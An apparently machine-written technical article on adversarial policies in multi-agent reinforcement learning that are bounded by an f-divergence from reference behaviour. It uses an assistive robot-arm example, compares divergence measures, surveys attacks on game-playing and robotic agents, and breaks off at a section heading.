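# Adversarial policies bounded by a divergence from reference behaviour

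## Background: attacking an agent through another agent's behaviour

An adversarial policy is a way of behaving that one agent learns in order to make another agent in the same environment do badly. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers mainly use adversarial policies to test a finished robot controller or game-playing program. They train an opponent or partner against it and see how it fails. A bounded adversary is trained for the same purpose, but its behaviour may differ from some ordinary reference behaviour, such as a model of how people move, by no more than a fixed amount. This limit addresses a problem with the earlier, unrestricted attacks.

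### Two agents in one environment

A robot arm might have the job of scratching an itch on the forearm of a person in a wheelchair. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested assistive robots on a simulated task of this kind. The state s at any moment consists of the angles of the robot's joints, the position of the person's arm and the location of the itch. Each action a is a small movement of the robot's joints. The robot chooses its actions according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, often from incomplete information, since the robot's sensors may not reveal where the itch is.

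After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward, a number that the designers chose to express what they want. Suppose they give one point for every time step in which the tip of the arm rests on the itch, and subtract five each time it presses too hard. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return is the total reward along that trajectory. A run with thirty steps of contact and one hard press has a return of 25.

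Many authors discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ a little below 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard form. Training is then a search for the policy with the highest average return, taken over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

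But the person also moves, and the robot's return depends on how they move. The usual model for this is the Markov game, which goes back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule P(s′|s, a, b), which gives the probability of the next state s′ when the agents take actions a and b in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and actions. If the robot follows policy π and the person follows policy ν, the robot's expected return is R(π, ν), so a robot policy has a separate expected return for each policy the person might follow.

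The two reward functions can be related in any way. In a zero-sum game, such as Go or a wrestling bout without draws, whatever one side gains the other loses. The robot arm and the person share one reward, for relieving the person's itch. The rewards of drivers on a road fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Tampering with the sensors, or moving in front of them

To build an adversarial policy, a researcher freezes the policy π of one agent, the victim, and trains the other agent, the adversary, to reduce the victim's return. Because the victim is frozen, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. When the adversary takes action b in state s, the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a, b), where P gives the game's transition probabilities and the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. This turns the two-player game into a single-agent problem that any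 standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set up the problem this way in *Adversarial Policies*. They defended the frozen victim as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. Their adversary could play against the victim as often as it liked but could not see inside the victim's network.

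Most attacks on reinforcement learning alter what the victim perceives directly, rather than through another agent's behaviour. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) added small disturbances to the screen images that Atari-playing programs receive. Performance fell on all four games and for all three training algorithms they tried. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) applies the same approach to surgical robots. It reports 620 physical experiments on two surgical subtasks, in which manipulated camera images, some disguised as changes of lighting, lowered the robots' success rate by 61% on average.

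Such attacks require access to the victim's inputs, which can be hard to get. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) give the example of air traffic control in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*. To falsify a radar reading, an attacker would have to reach the sensor or break into the communication system. It is much easier to fly a drone through the radar's field of view. Gleave and colleagues similarly noted that a pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish.

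In the wheelchair example, an attack on the sensors would edit the camera image so that the person's elbow appears ten centimetres to the left. An adversarial policy would instead move the elbow, and the robot can fail even though its observations are accurate.

### Wrestlers, runners and Go programs, 2019 to 2024

Later work, such as *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), credits Gleave and colleagues with introducing adversarial policies. Their experiments set the pattern that most later studies follow. The victims were simulated robots from a public collection. Another group had trained them for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against older versions of its opponent. The experiments used four contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line behind a blocker.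 Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The other two are forms of sumo, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary could not lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than normal opponents did.

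Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary had simply become a good blocker by blinding the runner, replacing its information about the opponent's position with a constant. Blinding hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw. Odd behaviour alone does not explain the result either, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. This suggests that the victims could cope with odd behaviour in general, but not with odd behaviour that an optimiser had selected against them. The argument is weaker for Kick and Defend, where the random and limp opponents won up to half of episodes.

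The attack did much worse in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues took this as evidence that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe. Victims observe 24 numbers describing the opponent's joints when it is a humanoid and 15 when it is an ant. This explanation may be right, but comparing two body types provides only weak evidence.

Retraining the runner against its adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner retrained against the adversary alone lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker. One retrained against both kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57%. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the originals had, but they used a different method, lying flat and tripping the runner up.

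These adversaries earned reward for their own wins, and a win for one side was usually a loss for the other. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that in many real games, one player's gain is not an equal loss for the other. Both players may lose points for a draw, and a strategy game may reward each player for gathering resources, which does the opponent little harm. An adversary that maximises only its own reward in such a game may simply gather resources. Guo and colleagues therefore trained theirs to maximise the difference between its own expected return and the victim's, so that it also benefited from lowering the victim's return. This requires the further assumption that the attacker can observe the victim's rewards as they arrive. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the new objective reached a win rate of 98%, against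 31% for the older method. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives are equivalent in a strictly zero-sum game.

The change of objective matters even more when the two agents share a reward, as the robot arm and the person do. An adversary that maximised its own reward would cooperate with the victim. Maximising the difference between the two returns wouldn't work either, because that difference is always zero. The remaining option is to minimise the victim's return, R(π, ν).

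Guo and colleagues also trained an adversary in ant sumo, where earlier adversaries had achieved little. In that simulation, a player who drops out of the ring before touching its opponent gets a draw. The new adversary learned to jump out, and so avoided losing about 88% of the time. Blinding the victim changed almost nothing here, whereas in You Shall Not Pass it raised the victim's rate of wins and draws from 26% to 98%. The ant sumo adversary had exploited a flaw in the scoring, so the 88% is hardly evidence about the victim.

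Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that strong agents can fail this way too. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program of the time. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well.

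Defences against such attacks soon failed. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of KataGo whose developers had added ring positions to its training. This version no longer lost to the original adversary, but training that adversary further, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, raised its win rate from zero to 92%. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a victim that a new adversary beat in 81% of games. The new adversary was trained with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, though it won less often when the victim searched more moves ahead. A Go program built on a different type of neural network also lost to ring attacks.

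### What a free adversary leaves open

The theoretical quantity behind these experiments is exploitability. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, define it for a two-player zero-sum game as the gap between the payoff that best play guarantees and the payoff a given policy gets against its worst-case opponent. They use it to compare controllers for four-legged robots that race each other to a touchdown line, and they tested their own controller on a physical robot against a human opponent. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the training may fail to find the most damaging opponent.

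This is a sensible thing to measure for a Go program or a racing robot. An opponent in Go has good reason to use a trick that works, and human experts learned the ring attack and beat KataGo with it.

Exploitability is a much stranger measure for an assistive robot, because it takes the worst behaviour possible, however unlikely, and outside zero-sum games that behaviour can defeat any policy. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity like driving. A careful driver cannot always escape someone who is determined to crash into them. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make a related argument about attacks on an agent's observations or on the physics of its environment. If the only route to a goal crosses a narrow bridge, and the attacker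 may do anything to an agent on it, then no policy gets across and the agent learns nothing from training against that attacker. In the wheelchair example, a person who keeps pulling their arm away will bring even a perfect robot's return close to zero. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this kind of behaviour self-sabotage.

Even when the failure does lie with the victim, its practical importance is unclear. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner loses 86% of episodes against the adversary, but that figure does not measure how often the runner would meet such an opponent. Random opponents win under 1% of episodes, which suggests that it would seldom meet one by accident. Liu and colleagues add that unrestricted adversaries behave so conspicuously that a still image can reveal them, and that the attack assumes complete control of the other agent,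 which a hijacker, for example, might not have.

The failures are still real. Gleave and colleagues thought adversarial policies useful even where nobody is hostile, because they reveal faults that ordinary testing misses, and the Go results support this. But someone deciding whether a robot arm may work beside a patient needs to know how it handles tremors, sudden stretches and a person leaning forward at the wrong moment. People do not move in arbitrary ways, as He and colleagues observe, and a robot might fail under a tiny, carefully chosen change in a person's movement while coping with large natural ones. They also note that very unnatural motion easily breaks most policies. But a search that stays too close to the movements the robot met in training may miss the failures worth finding.

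## The definition: lowest reward within a divergence budget

A bounded adversary's behaviour may differ from the reference behaviour only up to a limit. Since a policy is a probability distribution over actions, this can be a limit on how far apart the two distributions are. He et al. measure that distance with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961.

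### How far one behaviour is from another

Call the reference policy ρ and the adversary's policy ν. In a given state, the likelihood ratio ν(b)/ρ(b) compares how often the two policies take action b. A ratio of 3 means that the adversary takes it three times as often. An f-divergence applies a function f to each ratio and averages the results, weighting each action by how often the reference policy takes it:

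D_f(ν‖ρ) = E_ρ[f(ν/ρ)] = Σ_b ρ(b) f(ν(b)/ρ(b))

The function f must be convex (it never bends downwards), and f(1) must be 0. The ratios average to 1 under ρ, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the two policies match and, for the usual choices of f, only then.

Suppose that at some moment the person in the wheelchair either holds their arm still or stretches it. The reference person holds still 90% of the time and stretches 10% of the time, while the adversary stretches 30% of the time. The ratio of the adversary's probability to the reference person's is 0.78 for holding still and 3 for stretching. With f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence that He and colleagues mainly use, holding still contributes 0.04 and stretching, the rare action, contributes 0.40, almost all of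 the 0.44 total.

A person who never stretches has a divergence of 0.11, even though holding still is the most common action, because the divergence compares whole patterns of behaviour, including rare movements. The divergence is also asymmetric. For the adversary who stretches 30% of the time, swapping the two policies changes it from 0.44 to 0.19. Other choices of f give other measures, the most common being the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(t) = t ln t, which is 0.15 for the same adversary.

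A real run has many such moments, and He and colleagues compare distributions over whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the victim's actions, the other agent's actions and the environment's transitions. When the trajectory's probability under ν is divided by its probability under ρ, the victim's and environment's terms cancel, leaving the product of ν(b)/ρ(b) over all steps. The KL divergence is the expected logarithm of this product, so the divergence for a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

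If the reference person stretches with the same 10% probability at each of 100 steps, an adversary who always uses 30% has a total KL divergence of 15.4. Stretching with certainty at a single step adds 2.3 to the total. With a budget of 15.4, the adversary could therefore choose six moments to stretch with certainty and behave ordinarily the rest of the time. A budget for the whole run lets the adversary concentrate its deviation at the moment when the robot is most vulnerable, which a separate budget at each step would prevent.

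### The constrained problem

He and colleagues define the adversary as the solution to

minimise R(π, ν) over ν, subject to D_f(ν‖ρ) ≤ δ

where R(π, ν) is again the victim's expected return. Because the reward in their task is shared, the simulated person ends up working against the relief of their own itch. The definition doesn't depend on a shared reward, though. As Liu and colleagues point out, the contest becomes zero-sum once an attacker controls one agent in order to hurt the other, however the two were related before.

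The victim π is a robot that He and colleagues trained to work as well as possible with the reference person ρ and then froze. The robot has to infer the location of the itch from the person's movements during the task, and the adversary can exploit this by moving in unfamiliar ways that the robot may misread. Because the robot trained with ρ, the divergence from ρ also measures how far the test differs from the robot's training conditions.

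The reference person is a simulation that He and colleagues trained together with a robot to maximise the shared reward. They then kept the simulated person and trained a new robot to assist it. "Natural" movement here means movement like this simulated person's, and they acknowledge that the measure is only as good as the model. Recordings of people working with each other or with robots could replace the simulation, which would make the results more meaningful without changing the mathematics.

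With δ = 0, the adversary must behave exactly like the reference person, and the robot earns its normal return. As δ grows, the lowest achievable return can only fall or stay the same, because every policy that met the smaller budget also meets the larger one. With no limit, the problem becomes the unrestricted attack of Gleave and colleagues. In the two-action example, any δ of 9 or more is no restriction, because the largest possible chi-squared divergence is 9, which is that of a person who always stretches.

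### A price in place of a limit

It is hard to say what δ should be. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually fix the permitted disturbance in advance, but He and colleagues see no obvious value for human movement and prefer to examine the whole range. They therefore replace the limit with a penalty:

minimise R(π, ν) + λ D_f(ν‖ρ) over ν

The penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of divergence counts against the adversary's objective. A very large λ keeps the adversary close to the reference, and λ = 0 leaves it free to diverge.

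The two-action example shows how λ and δ correspond. Suppose the robot's return is 25 when the person holds still and 5 when they stretch. If the adversary stretches with probability q, the expected return is 25 − 20q and the chi-squared divergence is (q − 0.1)²/0.09. Setting the derivative of the penalised sum to zero gives q = 0.1 + 0.9/λ, capped at 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of stretching | Divergence, equal to the matching budget δ | Robot's expected return |
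|---|---|---|---|
| No finite price (reference person) | 0.1 | 0 | 23 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 or less | 1 | 9 | 5 |

An adversary with a divergence budget of δ = 0.44 chooses the same behaviour as one penalised 4.5 per unit of divergence. This penalty is also the rate at which extra budget lowers the return, so near δ = 0.44, raising the budget by 0.01 lowers the robot's return by about 0.045.

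The match between the constrained and penalised problems relies on convexity. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) applies the standard argument to an adversary that picks the distribution of the next state within a KL budget. The expected value is linear in the probabilities, the divergence is convex in them, and the reference distribution lies strictly inside the budget, so the two problems have the same optimal value when the penalty weight is chosen well. The argument extends to whole trajectories if the adversary may use any policy, including one that depends on the past.

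Neural networks have no such guarantee. He and colleagues found that as they raised λ, the simulated person's motion often switched abruptly from one mode to another, and its naturalness jumped. A sweep over λ will miss the budgets that fall inside such a jump.

The divergence that a given λ produces also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a stretch lost the robot 40 points instead of 20, an adversary with a λ of 4.5 would stretch half the time instead of 30% of the time. Two robots tested at the same λ may therefore face people who behave quite differently, so a fair comparison has to hold the divergence equal.

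Researchers face the same choice between a fixed penalty weight and a fixed limit when they train a policy to withstand attacks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that existing penalty methods for defending against false observations amount to solving a constrained problem with a fixed penalty weight. Their method adjusts the weight during training.

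### From the person's behaviour to the robot's surroundings

To the robot, the person is part of the environment. When the robot takes action a in state s, the next state s′ has probability

P_ν(s′|s, a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b)

An adversary changes these probabilities without touching the underlying rule P. Limbs and motors still obey the same physics, so even a perfect model of the environment would reveal nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues show that the change in what the victim experiences is also limited:

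D_f(P_ν(·|s, a)‖P_ρ(·|s, a)) ≤ D_f(ν(·|s)‖ρ(·|s))

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the result that passing two distributions through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart. Here the process is the environment, which turns the person's action into a next state.

To prove the inequality, we first write the ratio P_ν(s′)/P_ρ(s′), for any next state s′, as a weighted average of the action ratios ν(b)/ρ(b). Each action's weight is the probability that it led to s′ when the person follows ρ. Because f is convex, its value at this average is at most the weighted average of its values at the action ratios. Multiplying by P_ρ(s′) and summing over all next states gives the inequality.

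Suppose the person's elbow blocks the robot 10% of the time after they hold still and 60% of the time after they stretch. The reference person then blocks the robot 15% of the time, and the adversary who stretches 30% of the time blocks it 25% of the time. The chi-squared divergence between these outcomes is 0.08, compared with 0.44 between the two policies, because much of the difference in behaviour has no effect on where the elbow goes. The two divergences would be equal if the next state always revealed which action the person had taken.

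A small change in the robot's surroundings can still do a lot of damage over a long run. Liu and colleagues consider two policies whose total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, is at most ε in every state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the victim's expected return differs by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 this bound is 20,000ε, but the largest possible return is 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.005. In long tasks, the inequality therefore limits the difference in total return only weakly, even though the policies must stay close at each step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

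### Robust planning and imagined opponents

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning also starts from a limit on changes to the victim's transitions. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from nominal transition probabilities and lets the true ones lie anywhere in an uncertainty set around them. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses a KL budget δ for each state-action pair, and *ORVIT* (2025) allows other f-divergences. Researchers in this field look for the agent policy with the best worst-case return, whereas He and colleagues freeze the agent and look for the worst case.

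If the adversary has a budget δ in every state, the transitions it causes lie inside the uncertainty set of radius δ around P_ρ, by the data-processing inequality. A robot with a guaranteed return over that whole set therefore has the same guarantee against the bounded adversary. But the set also contains many transitions that a person could not cause, such as those in which the robot's motors slip more often. It also allows a separate worst case for each robot action, as if the person could see the robot's move before choosing their own. The guarantee may therefore be far too pessimistic about people.

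*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses one penalty for uncertainty about other agents' actions and another for uncertainty about the environment. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) considers only uncertainty about other agents, and its formula is the closest to the penalised problem above. Each player imagines an adversary who chooses the other player's policy to lower the first player's payoff, and who is penalised for departing from the other player's true policy. The penalty weight is 1/τ, so a larger τ means a more risk-averse player.

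This imagined adversary never acts in the game. Zhang and Mazumdar use it to make players cautious during training, which helps learning converge, and the adversary's reference changes whenever the real opponent learns. By contrast, He and colleagues keep the reference fixed and run the adversary against the robot to see what goes wrong.

### False observations and chosen targets

Attacks on a victim's sensors can use almost the same algebra. The false reading must usually lie within a small distance of the true state. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) turns this hard limit into a penalty for f-divergence from a uniform distribution over the permitted false readings. The formula resembles the penalised problem of He and colleagues, but its reference is random sensor noise. With zero divergence, this adversary picks false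 readings at random from the permitted range, whereas a bounded adversary behaves like an ordinary person.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, also minimise the victim's return within a KL budget. Their budget applies to the distribution of the victim's observations and actions, because the attacker wants to avoid detection. In one of their examples, an environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. The attacker always misreports the rarer state and misreports the more common one half the time. The victim then sees each state exactly as often as it would without the attack, so the divergence is zero, but its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6.

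A bounded adversary cannot do any harm at δ = 0, because its behaviour must match the reference exactly. By the data-processing inequality, limiting how far a person's behaviour diverges from the reference also limits how far the distribution of the robot's observations can shift. The converse does not hold, because an attacker may tamper with every observation while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

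Other attacks minimise a divergence instead of the victim's reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) studies an attacker who falsifies observations to steer the victim towards a chosen target policy. The attacker minimises the divergence between the victim's behaviour and that target. For example, the attacker might want a self-driving car to slow down at a particular crossing and cause congestion. This might hardly change the car's own reward, so a search for the lowest return could miss the attack.

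### A penalty on the agent's own policy

KL penalties are already common in ordinary reinforcement learning, where no attacker is involved. An agent maximises its return minus 1/β times the KL divergence between its own policy π and some default policy π₀, which keeps it from committing too heavily to a few actions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this agent solves the same problem as one that faces an adversary who alters its rewards. The adversary subtracts an amount Δr(a, s) from the reward for each action, subject to the condition

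Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(β Δr(a, s)) ≤ 1

in every state. The exponential makes large reductions expensive, so the adversary has to offset a cut for one action with an increase for another. Its most damaging choice is Δr(a, s) = (1/β) ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), which lowers the reward for actions that the agent takes more often than the default policy and raises it for actions that the agent takes less often. Averaged over the agent's own actions, the loss is exactly the KL penalty.

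Suppose a robot can approach the arm from above, for a reward of 1.39, or from the side, for a reward of 0. Its default policy chooses each approach half the time, and β is 1. With the KL penalty, the best policy is to approach from above 80% of the time. The imagined adversary cuts the reward for that approach by 0.47 and raises the other by 0.92, which leaves both at 0.92, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the agent is indifferent in this way among all the actions it still uses.

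Their result brings together several earlier ones. Later work has applied the same duality to other penalties. For example, *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the altered rewards that correspond to a bonus for visiting a wide range of states.

He and colleagues use a KL divergence to restrain the person, who changes the robot's transitions, whereas Brekelmans and colleagues use it to restrain the robot, and their imagined adversary changes only the rewards. They guarantee that the robot's expected return under any permitted change of reward will be at least the value of its penalised objective. This guarantee does not cover people who move in unfamiliar ways, so a robot trained with a KL penalty still needs testing against such people.

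The duality does apply to the bounded adversary itself. With a KL penalty, the adversary is an ordinary regularised agent whose reward is the victim's loss and whose default policy is the reference person's. It therefore hedges against errors in its estimate of what hurts the victim, and a higher λ makes it hedge against larger errors.

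## Which divergence, and what each one permits

A budget of 0.1 is meaningless unless the divergence is specified. Depending on the divergence, that budget can let the adversary cut a robot's average return by less than a tenth or by nearly two thirds.

### Six measures of one change

Suppose the person in the wheelchair behaves in one of four ways in each run. The reference person holds their arm still in 90% of runs, which gives the robot a return of 10. In 8% of runs they shift in their seat, for a return of 6, and in 1.9% they pull the arm away, for a return of 0. In the remaining 0.1% they lean suddenly into the robot's path and it hits them, for a return of −50. The average return is 9.43.

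KL(ν‖ρ), the chi-squared divergence and the total variation distance can all measure how far an adversary departs from the reference behaviour. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) defines three other f-divergences that can also measure this. The reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ‖ν), swaps the two policies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of each policy's KL divergence from their midpoint, (ν + ρ)/2. The triangular discrimination is Σ (ν − ρ)²/(ν + ρ).

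The table shows how far two changes diverge from the reference behaviour under each measure. In both, the adversary holds still in 80% of runs instead of 90%. The ten percentage points go either to shifting in the seat, which the reference person does fairly often, or to leaning into the robot's path, which they almost never do. The KL and Jensen–Shannon figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

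| Divergence | Allows behaviour the reference never shows? | Largest possible value | Cost of shifting more | Cost of leaning in more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, χ²(ν‖ρ) | No | No limit | 0.136 | 10.01 |
| KL(ν‖ρ) | No | No limit | 0.052 | 0.372 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Yes | 1.39 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρ‖ν) | Yes | No limit | 0.041 | 0.101 |
| Triangular | Yes | 2 | 0.044 | 0.104 |
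| Total variation | Yes | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The rows use different scales, so only the ratio between the last two columns can be compared across rows. Chi-squared is 74 times as large for leaning in as for shifting in the seat. The ratio is about 7 for KL(ν‖ρ) and between 2 and 3 for the next three measures. Total variation is the same for both movements because it depends only on how much probability moves, regardless of how rare the destination was.

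### Behaviour that the reference never shows

A policy's support is the set of behaviours to which it gives non-zero probability. The usual formula for an f-divergence divides by ρ(b), which is zero outside the reference's support, so the formula is undefined when the adversary gives probability to behaviours there. Sason and Verdú give a general version with an extra term, equal to the probability the adversary puts on those behaviours times the limit of f(t)/t as t goes to infinity.

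For KL(ν‖ρ), f(t)/t is ln t, which grows without limit, and for chi-squared it grows even faster. A single behaviour that the reference never produces, however improbable, therefore makes either divergence infinite, so no finite budget allows it. The limit of f(t)/t is 1 for the triangular discrimination, ln 2 for Jensen–Shannon and ½ for total variation. It is zero for reverse KL, which penalises only the probability that the adversary takes away from the reference's behaviours and becomes infinite if the adversary drops one of them altogether.

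If a divergence stays finite for actions the reference person never takes, even a small budget can permit very harmful behaviour. Suppose the person could also seize the robot's arm and wrench it, which the reference person never does, for a return of −500. With a total variation budget of 0.1, the adversary does this in 10% of runs, and the average return falls to −41.57. For a given budget, the damage depends on the worst thing a person can do in the simulator.

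In the assistive-robot experiments, He et al. call their measure the chi-squared divergence, but the formula derived in their appendix is Σ (ν − ρ)²/(ν + ρ), which is the triangular discrimination. (This equals twice the chi-squared divergence of ν from the midpoint of ν and ρ.) Their simulated people may therefore do things that the reference person never does, if λ, the weight on the penalty, is low enough. For example, suppose the reference person always holds still, for a return of 10, and the adversary can also do one new thing, for a return of −50. With a triangular penalty, the adversary never does the new thing when λ is 60 or more and always does it when λ is 15 or less. With an ordinary chi-squared or KL(ν‖ρ) penalty, it never does the new thing at any λ above zero.

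Whether a measure that rules out new behaviour is the safer choice depends on where the reference came from. He et al. represented their reference person by 40 recorded runs. If people do something in one run out of a hundred, 40 recordings have about a two-in-three chance of missing it. A divergence measured strictly against recordings that missed it would forbid an ordinary movement.

A model fitted to recordings usually has the opposite fault, since it gives some probability to almost everything. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this problem for agents that a KL penalty holds close to a learned imitation of trusted people. In a new situation, a careful imitator has too little data to rule out actions that those people would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that uncertainty. They also point out that KL divergences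 do not add up like distances, so the adversary and real people can both have a small divergence from the model while the adversary's divergence from real people is infinite. Their proof needs only one action that people never take and the model occasionally takes, because an adversary that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but will also occasionally take that action.

Support can also serve as a deliberate limit. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on false sensor readings, requires the attacker to stay within the support of an assumed noise distribution. Uniform noise over a small range gives the usual hard limit. If the noise follows a bell curve, every reading is possible, so only the penalty restrains the attacker.

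### How much damage a budget buys

For total variation, the adversary's best plan is to take probability from the behaviour that suits the victim most and give it to the one that suits it least. This yields the bound

R(π, ν) ≥ R(π, ρ) − TV(ν, ρ) × (highest return − lowest return)

In the example the returns span 60 points, so a total variation budget of 0.1 lets the average fall by 6, to 3.43. The person now leans into the robot's path in 10.1% of runs, about 100 times as often as before. Cohen and colleagues argue for similar reasons that total variation is a much worse restraint than KL, even when the reference is a perfect model of the trusted person.

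The reverse KL divergence and the triangular discrimination are hardly stricter here. Budgets of 0.1 leave average returns of 3.50 and 3.63.

The chi-squared bound uses the spread of the victim's returns with the reference person instead of their full range. The loss R(π, ρ) − R(π, ν) is the average, over the reference person's behaviour, of (1 − ν/ρ) times the amount by which each return exceeds the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the square root of the product of the averaged squares, so

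R(π, ν) ≥ R(π, ρ) − √(χ²(ν‖ρ) × Var_ρ(R))

where Var_ρ(R) is the variance of the victim's returns with the reference person. In the example this is 6.46, and a budget of 0.1 allows a loss of √0.646, or 0.80. The average return is then 8.63, and the person leans in during 0.84% of runs. The bound is exact here. It becomes loose only when the budget passes about 20, where the formula for the best adversary would give holding still a negative probability.

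For KL(ν‖ρ) the bound depends on an exponential average of the returns. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* uses it for uncertain physics, and in the present notation it is

R(π, ν) ≥ −λ ln E_ρ[exp(−R/λ)] − λδ

for every λ above zero, where R inside the average is the return of a single run. The best choice of λ makes the bound exact, and the adversary that achieves it multiplies the reference probability of each behaviour by exp(−R/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

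With λ = 20, the exponential average is 0.636. The first term of the bound is then 9.04, the adversary's divergence is 0.043 nats, and the average return is 9.04 − 20 × 0.043 = 8.18, so the robot looks only slightly worse than normal. Halving the penalty weight to λ = 10 lowers the average return to −7.09, which makes the robot look disastrous.

The cause is the exponential. Leaning in earns the robot 60 fewer points than holding still, so the adversary multiplies the odds of leaning in rather than holding still by exp(60/λ). This factor is about 20 at λ = 20, and halving λ squares it, to about 400. The reference odds are 1 to 900, so a twentyfold increase leaves leaning in rare, at 1.9% of runs, while a 400-fold increase makes it common, at 27%. The divergence also rises thirtyfold, from 0.043 to 1.32 nats, so the much greater damage uses a much larger divergence budget.

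The change between the two is continuous. The average return is 6.29 at λ = 15 and 1.87 at λ = 12. A coarse sweep over λ would still appear to show a jump, and some of the abrupt changes that He and colleagues saw as they varied λ may be steep but continuous changes like this one. A test that reported only the λ = 20 result would not show how close the robot is to a collapse, so tests need to report both the divergence and the return.

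A KL budget of 0.1 leaves an average return of 7.16, between the chi-squared and total variation results. Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2TV², converts this budget to a total variation of at most 0.22. The resulting bound on the loss is 13.4, although the true worst loss is 2.27. No conversion works in the other direction because, as Sason and Verdú note, two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence.

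### The price of a rare disaster

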